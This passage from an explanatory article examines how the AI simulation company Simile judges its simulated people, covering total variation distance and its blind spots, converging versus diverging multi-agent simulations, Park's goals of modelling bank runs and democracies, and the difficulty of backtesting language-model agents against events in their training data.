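For survey-style questions, Simile measures accuracy by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares for each answer. If 60% of agents like a product and 40% do not, while real people split 50/50, both differences are 0.10, so the distance is (0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.10. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

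Park told Sequoia Capital that a distance below 0.15 is "quite strong evidence for making decisions". The 60/40 simulation would meet that standard. Park compared Simile's work on such standards to how scientists settled on a threshold for statistical significance.

A simulation can meet the threshold and still lead to the wrong decision. If 55% of real customers prefer the old packaging and 55% of agents prefer the new, the distance is only 0.10, but the company will choose the packaging most customers like less. The threshold is more useful when one option is far ahead. The distance also treats all wrong answers alike, so on a seven-point scale, an agent that answers 6 for a person who would answer 7 is counted the same as one that answers 1.

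The threshold also does not measure whether each agent answers as its own person does. If 50 of 100 people answer yes, and only the agents of the other 50 answer yes, the distance is 0 even though every agent is wrong. The threshold covers one question at a time, so it cannot show whether agents would influence each other as people do.

### Simulations that converge or diverge

Park accepts that interacting agents need a different test. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked whether errors build up as agents talk to each other, he said it depends on the question. Some simulations converge, ending in much the same place despite small errors. His example was a social network, where a few people always end up with far more connections than the rest. Others, such as simulations of elections, diverge because small events can change the winner. For these he would run the simulation perhaps 100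 times and count how often each outcome occurs.

The distinction is useful, but neither kind of result shows that a simulation is accurate. Many rules of behaviour produce networks with a few well-connected members, so agents can reproduce that pattern without behaving much like people. Repeated runs show how much a simulation's outcome varies, but they can't reveal an error that all the runs share. Smallville's agents rarely refused a suggestion, and 100 runs with such agreeable characters could give a consistent but wrong picture of a town where people argue. Park told Sequoia Capital that nobody yet has a robust mathematical way to tell which simulations will converge, so a customer may not know in advance how much error is acceptable.

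### Bank runs, climate and democracy

Park's long-term hopes depend on interacting agents. Economists have asked him when bank runs happen. He would also like to use simulations to study why countries fail to cooperate on climate change, how to spot the early signs of a collapsing democracy, and how money began. He imagines a simulation that costs $100 million and takes months to run. Simile's stated aim is to simulate all eight billion people on Earth. He told Latent Space that he is more careful about politics, where Simile has done little work, because he wants to settle on safeguards first.

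Simile said in its February announcement that it had already built "the first AI simulation of society". Park was more modest when he spoke to Latent Space. He said that customers can learn a lot from thousands or tens of thousands of simulated people, and compared the state of the field to language models at the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were useful but had a long way to go.

No published result shows that his agents can explain a bank run or the fall of a democracy. Such a result would be hard to get because democracies collapse rarely and in different circumstances, whereas a pharmacy can check a simulation against a new survey within weeks. Park acknowledged part of this difficulty when he told Latent Space that the world "happens once".

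CVS Health suggests checking large simulations against the past by testing whether they would have predicted last year's events. With a language model, this only works for events missing from its training data, since otherwise the model may reproduce an outcome it was trained on. In Social Simulacra, Park avoided this problem by testing GPT-3 on 50 communities created after its release. The same approach would be difficult for bank runs, because there are few new ones to test on.
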